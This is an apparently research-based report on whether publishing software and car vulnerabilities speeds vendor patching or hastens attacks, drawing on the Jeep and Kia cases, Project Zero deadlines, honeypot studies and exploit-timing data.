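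Nobody is known to have used the research to take over a stranger's car. NHTSA looked for such cases while checking whether the recall had worked, and *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004* reproduces its summary. It found 30 reports of theft or odd behaviour that owners thought hacking had caused or might have caused. Owners had sent 26 of them after the *Wired* article. Most concerned equipment such as the radio or air conditioning, three described engine stalls and one described sudden acceleration. None matched the steering and braking effects that Miller and Valasek had shown, and NHTSA could not confirm hacking in any of them. Reports probably increased after 21 July mainly because people had read about the hack.

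Four owners sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman, which made the entertainment system, arguing that they would have paid less for their cars had they known of the weakness. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the owners had not produced evidence that they overpaid. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* quotes the court's statement that the Jeep in the *Wired* test was the only Chrysler vehicle that had been successfully hacked.

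This evidence is weakened by the fact that the attack left almost no forensic trace, as Miller (2019) pointed out in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*. He and Valasek had attacked their Jeep hundreds of times, and it had never reported a problem to Chrysler. An isolated intrusion could have escaped notice, but many attacks on steering or brakes would have been much harder to miss because drivers would have crashed or complained.

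In August 2016 Miller and Valasek returned to Black Hat with the same Jeep. A year earlier they could turn the wheel or apply the brakes only at very low speed, and now they could do both at high speed. Fowler (2016), in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, reports Fiat Chrysler's reply that they had shown no new remote way into the car. The company also said that its earlier fixes would have prevented anyone from carrying out the attack remotely, which Miller and Valasek disputed. They had worked with physical access to the car and extended the damage an intruder could do once inside its systems, but they had not defeated the 2015 repair. Naked Security's later statement that they had hacked the patched Jeep too is therefore misleading.

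They then gave up car hacking and in 2017 put their research notes and several tools online, though they had earlier been cautious about releasing everything. Decipher's *Hacker History* quotes Miller saying that they had released full details of all their work and nobody had used it maliciously. He could not have known that for certain, but his claim is consistent with what NHTSA and the court found.

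The release also disappointed Miller. By 2019 he and Valasek had published more than 300 pages and all their tools, hoping many others would join in. But he could name only one group that had produced similar work, Keen Security Lab in China, which had broken into a Tesla. He put this down partly to the cost of starting. Material that few researchers could build on was probably of limited use to criminals too, so the cost may explain the lack of both research and attacks.

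Other manufacturers' responses are difficult to measure. After Keen's attack, Tesla added a check on software installed in a key component of its cars, but Miller complained that outsiders could not find out how many other carmakers had done the same. NHTSA also examined similar Harman radios in Volkswagens, Audis and Bentleys. Claims Journal (2016) concluded from the agency's documents that fears of a widespread weakness appeared unfounded.

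Public bodies responded to the hack, although not every measure that summer resulted from it. CERT/CC published a note on the vulnerability that refers readers to the researchers' paper. On 21 July, the day *Wired* published its article, two senators introduced a bill that would have directed NHTSA to develop standards for isolating a car's critical software and detecting attacks. They must have been preparing the bill before the article appeared.

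Miller and Valasek eventually joined the industry they had criticised. Both worked for General Motors when they gave a 2025 conference keynote, *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

Publication went much worse for owners of certain Hyundai and Kia cars. Millions of these cars sold in the United States had no electronic immobiliser, a device that keeps the engine from starting without the right key. During the COVID-19 pandemic, thieves posted videos showing an easy way to steal them, whereas the video of the Jeep losing power had taught viewers almost nothing about how to cause the failure. The thefts became a social media craze known as the "Kia Challenge".

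By February 2023, the craze had led to at least 14 reported crashes and eight deaths, according to NHTSA's *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft*. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which studies American insurance claims, had first reported a rise in thefts in December 2021. Theft claims kept rising and spread to more states and model years, and vandalism claims later rose too. Insurance claims cannot show where thieves learned the method, but the geographical spread is what one would expect if the videos were teaching it. *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), from the insurers' road safety institute, IIHS, treats the videos as the start of the trend.

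Hyundai and Kia had no equivalent of Sprint's block. In February 2023, more than a year after HLDI's first report, they began offering free software in phases for about 8.3 million vehicles. They also supplied police agencies with more than 26,000 steering wheel locks for owners. The software cut theft claims by more than half among cars that had it. But IIHS reported that by December 2023 only 30% of the eligible Hyundais and 28% of the eligible Kias in HLDI's records had it. The companies put the share at about 60% in July 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Software Upgrades for Hyundai, Kia Help Cut Theft Rates, HLDI Research Finds* (2024).

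Upgraded cars still had high theft rates. HLDI suspected that many drivers were not activating the protection, which works only if they lock the car with the key fob instead of the switch on the door. Automotive Dive explains that some cheaper versions cannot take the software because they have no alarm system, and Kia developed a protective part for them. Thieves also kept trying. The Drive reports that vandalism claims increased as the software spread, probably because people were damaging cars they then failed to steal.

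The two cases differ first in the skill an attacker needed. Someone who wanted to steal a Kia needed only the video. Miller and Valasek were experts who spent about a year on the Jeep, and they expected other experts to need months even with their published work.

Attackers also had more to gain from the thefts than from hacking a Jeep remotely. Controlling a stranger's Jeep offers no obvious way to make money, and Miller called car hacking "a tough way to hurt someone". A thief gets a car to drive or sell, and those who joined the challenge could also get an audience online.

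Sprint could protect the Jeeps through its own network within days, while each Hyundai or Kia needed its own upgrade. Miller and Valasek had also given the manufacturer months of warning, whereas the thieves gave none. Because the cases differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot establish how much each difference mattered. Even with a warning, many Kias might have remained vulnerable, because about 40% of the eligible cars still lacked the software nearly a year and a half after its release.

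## Evidence that disclosure makes vendors patch faster

Cisco and Fiat Chrysler both released fixes before the public talks about their products, so neither case shows clearly how much the prospect of publicity sped up the work. Economists have tried to measure the effect across hundreds of flaws, and some research teams that set vendors a publication deadline track how vendors respond. Most of this evidence suggests that publication, or the threat of it, leads vendors to patch sooner, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

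### What a vendor weighs

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, treat the timing of a patch as a choice about costs. The vendor picks the patch time that minimises the cost of developing the patch plus the share of its customers' losses that it bears itself:

V(τ) = C(τ) + λ L(τ, T)

τ is the number of days the vendor takes to release the patch, and T is the day the flaw becomes public. C is the development cost, which falls as τ grows because a rushed patch pulls engineers off other work. L is the customers' expected loss from attacks, which rises with τ. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of that loss, for example through lost sales and a worse reputation.

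The vendor gains by waiting as long as another day saves more in development than it adds to the losses the vendor bears. Its best date is the one where the two are equal:

−C′(τ) = λ ∂L/∂τ

Disclosure increases the right-hand side because more attackers can then use the flaw, so each further day without a patch costs customers more. It may also raise λ, since delay hurts the vendor's reputation more once customers know about the flaw.

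As a hypothetical example, suppose that each extra day of delay saves a vendor $5,000 and that the vendor bears a tenth of its customers' losses. If the flaw is secret and customers' expected losses are $20,000 a day, waiting a day costs the vendor $2,000, so it waits. If the flaw is public and expected losses are $100,000 a day, waiting a day costs the vendor $10,000, so it saves money by releasing the patch now. A vendor that knows the publication date in advance can finish the patch before then, so a deadline may speed up patching without anyone publishing an unpatched flaw.

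Because λ is normally below one, the vendor ignores part of the harm caused by its delay. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), an earlier theoretical paper, shows that such a vendor typically patches later than would be best for society. A body such as CERT/CC can push it to patch sooner by shortening the period before publication. More time does not always produce a better patch. But the model implies that publicity will achieve little if the vendor bears almost none of the losses or cannot work faster at a reasonable cost.

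### The measurement from 2000 to 2003

To test the idea, Arora and colleagues combined records of 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003, drawn from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected vulnerability reports. One vulnerability can affect several vendors, each of which has to release its own patch, so the sample has 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs.

They used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study survival. The hazard is the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it has not already done so. A common form of the model is:

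h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βD(t) + γX)

The baseline h₀(t) is the patching rate on day t for a typical secret flaw. D(t) is 0 while the flaw is secret and 1 once it is public. X stands for other features, such as severity, and γ for their weights. The key number is exp(β), the factor by which disclosure multiplies the daily rate. The method also uses flaws still unpatched when the study ended. A simple average of patch times would leave those out and make vendors look faster than they were.

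Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If 2% of the vendors still working on a secret flaw would release a patch that day, nearly 5% would if the flaw were public. Arora and colleagues also estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by about 35 days. The higher daily rate does not cut the total wait to two-fifths, because the rate changes over time.

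The estimated number of days varies more between versions of the study than the estimated likelihood of patching. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), a conference version, estimated that disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner. It also found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, or 2.37 times as likely, which is close to the later figure.

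Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC communicated better with vendors and gave them useful analysis, so who reports a flaw may matter as well as the publicity. The researchers repeated the analysis on another public data set and got consistent results.

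### Whether disclosure was the cause

Derek Jones's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016) reanalyses data that the researchers had released. In the unadjusted data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than those that only the vendor knew about, the opposite of what the study would suggest. Jones suspected that people tended to report the most serious flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, he concluded that patches took about 35% longer when disclosure was private. The gap was about 90% for low-severity flaws and 13% for high-severity ones.

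This adjusted result only weakly supports the original study, because Jones seems to have interpreted his model's coefficients in the wrong direction. The event in the model is the release of a patch, so a higher rate normally means a shorter wait. Under that interpretation, his coefficients imply that vendors patched private flaws of average severity at 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001 and 1.4 times in 2002, but at only 0.7 times the rate in 2003. They also imply that open-source vendors patched faster, as Arora and colleagues found, whereas Jones's interpretation would mean they patched more slowly.

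The reanalysis has other problems. It counts 2,081 patches, more than the 1,429 pairs in the main study, so Jones may have used a different data set or counted some flaws twice. His model also fits poorly, with an R² of 0.148 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, and he called his averaging "hand waving". His results cast doubt on the study but are not solid enough to overturn it.

The flaws were not randomly assigned to secrecy or publication, so the estimate could be biased in either direction, even after adjusting for severity. Researchers may publish because a vendor has ignored their report, which would make slow vendors more common among the disclosed cases and disclosure look less effective than it is. They may also publish just before an expected patch, making disclosure look more effective than it is.

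The data are also more than twenty years old, and practice has changed. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites a large analysis in which vendors had fixed 80% of vulnerabilities before disclosure since 2008. For those vulnerabilities, the choice is no longer whether to publicize an unpatched flaw or keep it secret. But some flaws still become public before a patch exists. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 1,396 reports about Python packages, in which 41% of the flaws were fixed only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

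Repeating the 2010 study would require knowing when each vendor learned of each flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe an earlier framework that lists nine dates in the life of a vulnerability, including this one. Its creators could illustrate it only with flaws whose dates they knew first-hand, because vendors and coordinators seldom publish such dates.

### Vendors under a deadline

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days before it discloses a flaw, with up to 14 more if a fix is nearly ready. For more than a decade before adopting a deadline, its researchers had let vendors set the disclosure date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), on a page it updated in July 2025, many fixes in that period took over six months and some never came. Under the deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time.

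The table breaks this record down and adds a count of the individual reports in two public Google Project Zero logs, *Reporting Transparency 2025* and *Reporting Transparency*. The last two rows cover only reports whose 90 days had run out. A few entries lack a fix date and may be reports that the vendor closed without changing anything.

| When Project Zero reported the flaws | Flaws | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed in the extra 14 days | Later or not yet fixed |
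|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 February 2015 | 204 | 83% | No extension available | 17% |
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 80% | 7% | 13% |

Vendors met the 90-day limit about as often before February 2015 as in the following decade, so the higher success rate since then comes almost entirely from the extension. The results since June 2025 are worse, although they cover only 84 flaws. During that period Project Zero announced each report's existence within about a week, without technical details, but this did not visibly speed vendors up. Of the six flaws in the last row that were still unfixed in November 2026, five were in Google's own Android or Pixel products.

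Average fix times are slightly more encouraging. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, reported that they fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Microsoft's average fell from 85 to 76 days and Apple's from 71 to 64. But with the 2019 mix of vendors held constant, about two-thirds of the overall fall comes from a miscellaneous group of vendors that received fewer reports. That group's average fell from 63 days to 29. Schoen warned that the team might have looked at different products within the group.

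In 2020, Project Zero began withholding the details of each flaw until day 90 even if the patch came earlier, so a vendor that patched sooner gave its users more time to install the fix before publication. Willis (2021) wrote that the team saw no significant shift in the time vendors took to develop patches. Vendors may respond much more to the date on which they will look bad than to a reward for finishing early.

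A comparison with another programme also suggests that the deadline matters. The Zero Day Initiative passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix the flaws. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, close to the limit. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) examined the programme's more recent reports to 13 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Before an AI company gave these organisations early access to a new model, they had fixed only 28% of the reported flaws within 90 days. Under Project Zero's shorter deadline, from 2019 to 2021, Microsoft fixed 76% of its reported flaws within 90 days, Apple 87% and Google 95%.

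The gap is too large to dismiss, but the two programmes differ in more than the deadline. They report different flaws, and the figures come from different years. Schoen also thought vendors might act faster on Project Zero's reports because they trust the team's work. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so vendors may have achieved part of the speed by delaying other repairs.

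Project Zero's most direct evidence tracks individual vendors over time. One vendor became 40% faster over seven years at responding to reports about the same product, and another began releasing security updates twice as often in response to the policy. Project Zero names neither company, and other pressures on them may have grown in the same years. Still, a deadline could plausibly speed up patching by making updates more frequent, because much of the delay comes after engineers have written the fix. In Schoen's figures for web browsers, a Chrome fix took about 5 days to appear in the public source code and another 25 to reach a release. A fix for WebKit, the engine in Apple's browser, took about 12 days and then another 61.

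Vendors can patch even faster when attackers are already using a flaw. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reports that such flaws remained unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34. This fits the cost model, since customers' losses are then real, but it is evidence about the effect of attacks more than the effect of publication.

### More flaws to fix

Pressure speeds up patching only if vendors have time to fix the flaws, and AI systems have sharply increased the number of flaws found. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected large technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Mosk estimates that these companies more than doubled their disclosures compared with Chinese companies, which could not use the model. They took no longer than before to fix the flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported, and the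 data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The measure leaves out flaws that the companies had found but not yet disclosed, so a backlog could be growing unseen.

Outside maintainers, who often look after open-source projects, have coped less well. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes that report flaws. Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the reports that finders had selected carefully, but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk, with the lowest rate for 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly. The programmes also differ in the age and seriousness of the flaws they report, so the method of reporting cannot explain the whole difference. But a publication date probably does less to speed up a maintainer with hundreds of waiting reports than a company with a security department.

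### A released patch is not an installed one

All these figures cover only the time until the vendor releases a fix. Users may wait longer, because another company may first have to build the fix into its own product. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", and its length varies. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for their users, had a median delay of one day in Mosk's data. But when Samsung fixed a flaw in its image software on 7 October 2025, the first phone that Google Project Zero knew to be protected got the update three weeks later. For 46 of the 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had closed by early November, Project Zero lists the date of the first protected device as unknown.

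Installing a patch takes longer still. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for office software could take more than six months to reach 90% of computers. They also cite measurements in which automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Publicity may not make companies act faster. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that releasing an exploit before the patch created no sense of urgency among companies to fix the problem.

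## Evidence that published exploits bring attacks forward

Publicity tends to make vendors release patches sooner, but attackers respond to it too. Researchers have measured the attackers' response using decoy computers, antivirus records and alerts from company networks. Most found that attacks start sooner and reach more targets once a flaw or a working exploit is public. It is less clear whether the total number of attacks rises. None of the studies can fully separate the effect of publication from the seriousness of the flaws that people choose to publish.

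### What an attacker weighs

The vendor's choice of when to patch has a counterpart in the attacker's choice of whether to attack. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, treat it as a comparison of costs and gains. In their model, using a flaw pays if:

κ [ρ n (1 − θ) − c] > C₀

n is the share of all computers that have the flaw, and θ is the share of those that their owners have already fixed. An attack aimed at random therefore succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). ρ is the gain from each success, c is the cost of each attempt and κ is the number of attempts the attacker can make. C₀ is the cost of developing or obtaining an exploit in the first place.

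Suppose that 2% of computers have a flaw and that owners have fixed half of those, so one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If a success is worth $50 and an attempt costs 10 cents, then 10,000 attempts bring in $4,000 more than they cost. An attacker who had to spend $20,000 developing an exploit would not attack. If published code cuts that expense to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable. But if the same publication leads owners to fix 90% of the affected computers, the attempts bring in only as much as they cost, and the attacker loses the $1,000.

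Publication lowers C₀ and tells more attackers that the flaw exists, but it can also raise θ. The model does not determine which effect is larger, but it suggests that the balance changes over time, because attackers can use published code immediately while owners take weeks or months to install a patch. Arora and colleagues expected attacks to jump after publication and then decline.

### Sooner and wider, but not clearly more

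To test this, Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They recorded the traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, then searched it for attacks on 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. Some of the vulnerabilities were still secret, some were public but had no patch, and the rest were public and had a patch.

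One study compared changes in attacks on published and secret flaws, and estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. This estimate is an average of eight comparisons between successive periods, and the increase comes entirely from the first three. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, so a burst of attacks on one or two of them could have produced much of the result.

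The estimates for patches are even less stable. In the simple comparison, patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. When Arora and colleagues held each flaw's fixed characteristics constant, a patch appeared to add 0.17 attacks a day. When they also allowed for the time since publication and patching, a patch again appeared to reduce attacks. In the raw averages, secret flaws drew the most attacks, at 0.55 a day, compared with 0.45 for public flaws without a patch and 0.07 for patched ones. Attackers may have known about some of the secret flaws, or the search may have mistaken other traffic for attacks on them.

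Arora and colleagues found that when a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average, compared with 16 days when a patch was released with the announcement. They concluded that patches help attackers develop exploits, since a patch contains information about the fault it repairs. Vendors may also have been more likely to patch the flaws that attackers found most attractive, which would produce the same difference.

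*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that had gone through full disclosure with flaws that finders had first reported privately. The data were 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for signs of known attacks. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of the firms.

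The total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. The two could still differ in harm. A thousand attempts against fifty firms can do more damage than a thousand against ten, because one successful attempt may be enough to compromise a firm. Early attacks also hit more unpatched computers.

In a summary for LSE Business Review, the two researchers took the earlier end of the attacks as a sign that full disclosure also speeds up defence. They reasoned that attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so firms must have protected themselves sooner. They therefore declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better. The inference is plausible but indirect, because an alert records an attempted attack but doesn't show whether it succeeded or whether the firm had installed a patch. Attackers might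 also have moved on because they or their rivals already controlled most of the computers they wanted.

Full disclosure had a greater effect when people were reporting many other flaws at the same time. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately concentrate on busy periods, when security staff are overloaded. If so, the same disclosure could do more harm in a busy month than in a quiet one.

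As in the studies of patch speed, nobody assigned flaws to full or limited disclosure at random, so attackers might have targeted the fully disclosed ones quickly anyway.

### Flaws that attackers already had

Attackers sometimes know of a flaw long before the public does. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) describe their 2012 study of records from Symantec's antivirus products on Windows computers. They identified malicious files that exploited known vulnerabilities, then checked download records from 11 million computers to see when each file first appeared. They define a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers use before its public disclosure, and they found 18 from 2008 to 2011. Nobody had previously reported 11 of these as zero-days.

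The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, according to Bilge and Dumitras, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

That factor is the largest increase they found, not a typical one. The number of variants, meaning different malicious files that exploit the same flaw, also rose steeply. Attackers can create many variants by repackaging one exploit, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging alone could explain the increase. They thought it more likely that other malicious programs had started using exploits already proven in real attacks.

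The method may exaggerate the contrast because it could find a file only if Symantec's software later recognised it on somebody's computer. If attackers used a variant quietly and stopped using it before Symantec could recognise it, that variant is missing from the pre-disclosure count.

The study still gives good reason to think that disclosure spreads attacks from a few chosen targets to many ordinary users. It cannot show how much a researcher's published exploit would add, because working exploits for these 18 flaws already existed and other criminals could have copied them. Disclosure also hurts the attackers who had the flaw to themselves. Bilge and Dumitras mention that buyers of secret exploits sometimes pay in instalments and make each later payment only if there is still no patch.

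They also examined flaws that attackers first used only after disclosure. For 42% of these, exploitation began within 30 days.

### Exploit code before the patch

None of these studies isolates the effect of releasing working code. The best-known attempt is Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, from 2021. Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. It commissioned the report and supplied most of the data, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, did the analysis. Evidence that public code predicts attacks helps sell such software, although this does not make the evidence wrong.

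The report covers almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. It combines scans of computers at nearly 500 organisations with attack records from the security company Fortinet and other sources. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation occurred 98 days earlier on average than when the patch came first.

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6*, which followed 473 exploited vulnerabilities from 2019, had put the difference at only 47 days. The later volume warns readers not to give either number too much weight, because the gap between the two groups widens the longer researchers watch. The chart behind the 98-day figure tracks cumulative attack activity over two years, not the date of the first attack, although a Cyentia Institute summary says that exploitation "starts" 98 days earlier.

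In Cyentia's data, owners fixed flaws slightly more slowly when exploit code came out before the patch. They took about 63 days on average to fix a flaw when the code came first and 53 days when the patch did. They took 112 days to fix half of the affected systems when the code came first, compared with 97 when the patch came first. This is slight evidence against the idea that early code might help defenders on balance by making owners fix their systems sooner.

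This result is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. Cyentia measured how fast owners installed fixes, counting from the date the vulnerability entered the CVE list rather than the date the patch came out. If code came before the patch, the patch was probably late, so owners had to wait longer before they could install it. That wait could account for the entire ten-day difference. Kenna Security also says the result undermines the argument that early code brings quicker patches, but Cyentia didn't measure how fast vendors released patches. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the estimate that disclosure brings patches forward by about 35 days.

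Cyentia rejected the explanation that the attacks were happening anyway and early code only helped defenders notice them. Detection systems need a signature, a description of what an attack looks like, and public code makes one easier to write. If signatures had revealed attacks already under way, detections should have jumped as soon as the signatures were in place. For 17% of the vulnerabilities, the first detection came on the day of the signature, but less than 0.2% of all activity recorded over the study occurred on that day. Signatures also tended to appear more quickly when the patch came before the code.

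Better detection cannot account for most of the activity, which built up slowly over months. But the first-day figure of 17% makes the start dates less certain, because attacks on roughly one flaw in six may have begun before anyone could see them.

The remaining explanation was that publishing exploit code early helps attackers. Among vulnerabilities exploited in the wild, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Cyentia concluded that releasing exploits before patches, and perhaps releasing them at all, helps attackers more than defenders. But these figures compare flaws that had public code at any time with flaws that had none, so they are evidence about public code in general and do not measure the harm of releasing it before a patch.

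The 98-day figure does concern the order of events, but some of the 98 days may reflect slow patching rather than earlier attacks, because Cyentia measured exploitation from the date of the patch. Suppose that two flaws become public on the same day, exploit code for both appears ten days later, and attackers begin to use both on day 60. If one vendor patches on day 5 and the other on day 50, the second flaw is exploited 45 days sooner after its patch, even though attacks on both flaws began on the same day.

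### Whether attackers and code writers choose the same flaws

If researchers and criminals are drawn to the same flaws, criminals will attack flaws with public exploit code more often than other flaws, even if they never read the code.

Kenna's own figures show that the connection between public exploit code and attacks is strong but far from complete. Of the vulnerabilities in volume 7, 6.5% had exploit code, 3.7% had recorded attacks, and 1.3% had both. A fifth of the vulnerabilities with public code therefore had recorded attacks, compared with between 2% and 3% of the others. But about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that attackers used had no known public code.

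The relationship between public exploit code and exploitation also varies between products. Attackers exploited an unusually large share of the flaws in Adobe's products, while an unusually large share of those in Apple's products had public exploit code. Kenna Security calls the overall relationship "fairly loose".

Cyentia was inconsistent about common causes. Volume 6 shows a sharp rise in the release of exploit code around the day of the patch. Cyentia wrote that this looked causal but more probably reflected a general realisation that the flaw was important. A few pages later, it found that attacks increased after the release of code, and this time it thought inferring a cause might not be "a leap too far". The same general realisation could explain both increases.

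A narrower comparison in volume 7 partly answers the objection. Cyentia looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's computer, which are among the most useful to criminals. Among these flaws, the difference in activity between those with and without public code grew to nearly 30 times. The difference therefore can't be explained only by more of the flaws with public code being of this dangerous type, though they may still be easier to exploit than other flaws of the same type.

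The multiples may also be too high because of how the sensors work. Public code makes an attack easier to both carry out and recognise, so sensors probably miss more attacks on flaws that have no public code. Companies also test their own defences with published exploits, and Kenna Security acknowledges that some of the recorded activity comes from such tests. The records count attempts, including those on computers that do not have the affected product.

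Individual cases are suggestive but have the same ambiguity. SC Media reports that honeypots run by the security company Trustwave detected attacks on one prominent flaw six days after someone posted a proof of concept. Attackers could have adapted the code in that time, but a skilled attacker could also have written a separate exploit. The worms of 2001 are more direct evidence, because some of them contained published code and even its file names. At least some attackers do use what researchers release, so publication probably causes part of the 15-fold difference, though nobody has established how much.

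### What the dates record

All these comparisons depend on knowing when attacks began, but the available dates often record something else. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when exploit code was published. All of these came from Exploit-DB, a public collection of exploits.

This error is especially serious for research on disclosure because it creates the connection researchers are looking for. It makes an attack appear to start on the day that code comes out, even if no attack took place. After the error was corrected, the number of flaws that attackers appeared to have used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

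In eWeek's report on the 2012 study, Dumitras said that much previous work had used the creation dates of public proofs of concept to estimate how long zero-day attacks lasted. He and Bilge instead looked for files from real attacks.

Other errors make attacks seem later than they were. A catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the usual source for attack dates, can list a flaw only after someone has noticed an attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA opened its catalogue on 3 November 2021 with 287 vulnerabilities, and that date does not show when attackers began exploiting any of them. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) compared CISA's dates with their own recorded traffic. In half of the cases, they saw attacks more than 30 days before CISA listed the flaw.

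Averages can also mislead, because a few extreme cases can dominate them. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,807 vulnerabilities and reports public exploits for 3,164 of them. The median time until an exploit was published was two days, but the mean was 91 days. Most of these exploits came out almost at once, but a minority took months or years and pulled the mean up. The mean alone would wrongly suggest that defenders usually had three months before an exploit became public. These figures also cover only the publication of exploits, not attacks.

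The same caution applies to a widely noticed figure in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which reports on investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, the part of Google that helps organisations after break-ins. Mandiant estimated the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, so on average attacks began a week before the patch came out. The mean alone does not establish Kutscher's conclusion that exploitation before a patch is now routine. If attackers used nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean would also be minus seven days.

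The table sets several of these intervals side by side. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's medians leave out cases in which the event came before disclosure.

| Source | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Publication to first attack on a honeypot | Mean of 40 days without a patch, 16 with one |
| Householder and colleagues | Time until someone publishes an exploit | Median of 2 days, mean of 91 |
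| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure to first recorded proof of concept, for exploited flaws | Median of 610 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure to first evidence of exploitation | Median of 298 days |
| Kutscher | Patch to first exploitation | Mean of −7 days |

The results measure different things, so they do not contradict one another. The 298 days often end on the day a catalogue listed the flaw, while Mandiant tries to estimate when attackers first used it. The 610 days end with the first proof of concept in the databases that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy searched, but someone may have published another elsewhere much earlier. Subtracting one of these numbers from another, or treating them as a trend, would therefore give a meaningless answer.

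### Attacks that come before a public exploit

The share of exploited vulnerabilities that were used as zero-days is better evidence than the mean that many attacks don't depend on publication. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier Mandiant analysis of 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, of which attackers had used 97 (70%) as zero-days. Kenna Security, by contrast, found in volume 6 that only about 11% of exploited flaws were exploited before the patch.

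Mandiant and Kenna studied different years, but they also used different methods. Mandiant investigates break-ins, often by skilled groups such as spies, who may use a secret flaw against a few chosen victims. Kenna relied largely on sensors that recognise known attacks, which detect broad campaigns much better than quiet ones. Secret flaws are probably common in the break-ins Mandiant investigates and rarer in everyday attacks.

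An attack that comes before the patch may still come after the exploit's publication. According to volume 6, about a quarter of exploit code came out before there was a patch, and attackers could have used it. Showing whether publication played a part therefore requires the exploit's release date as well as correct dates for the patch and the attack.

Pauley and colleagues compared the dates of the public announcement, the first public exploit and the first attack for 63 vulnerabilities, but they had no patch dates. They ran about 300 servers at a time on Amazon's cloud to record any traffic sent to them. From March 2021 to March 2023, the servers used about five million internet addresses and received 146,000 attempts to exploit these vulnerabilities. The researchers kept all the traffic and searched it afterwards, so they could identify attacks made before anyone had written a signature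 to detect them. They excluded vulnerabilities whose signatures had matched harmless or unrelated traffic.

The flaw was public before the first observed attack in 90% of cases, but a public exploit came before that attack in only 39%. Attacks were most frequent just after the flaw was published and continued for months or years.

Volume 6 has a much higher figure, with public code preceding exploitation in about 70% of cases. Part of the difference may be that Pauley and colleagues could search old traffic for attacks that came before a signature existed, which ordinary sensors miss. Their sample is also small and unusual. It contains only flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet, most of them severe, and only attacks that reached Amazon's addresses. Attackers may have struck other targets earlier, which could only lower the 39% figure.

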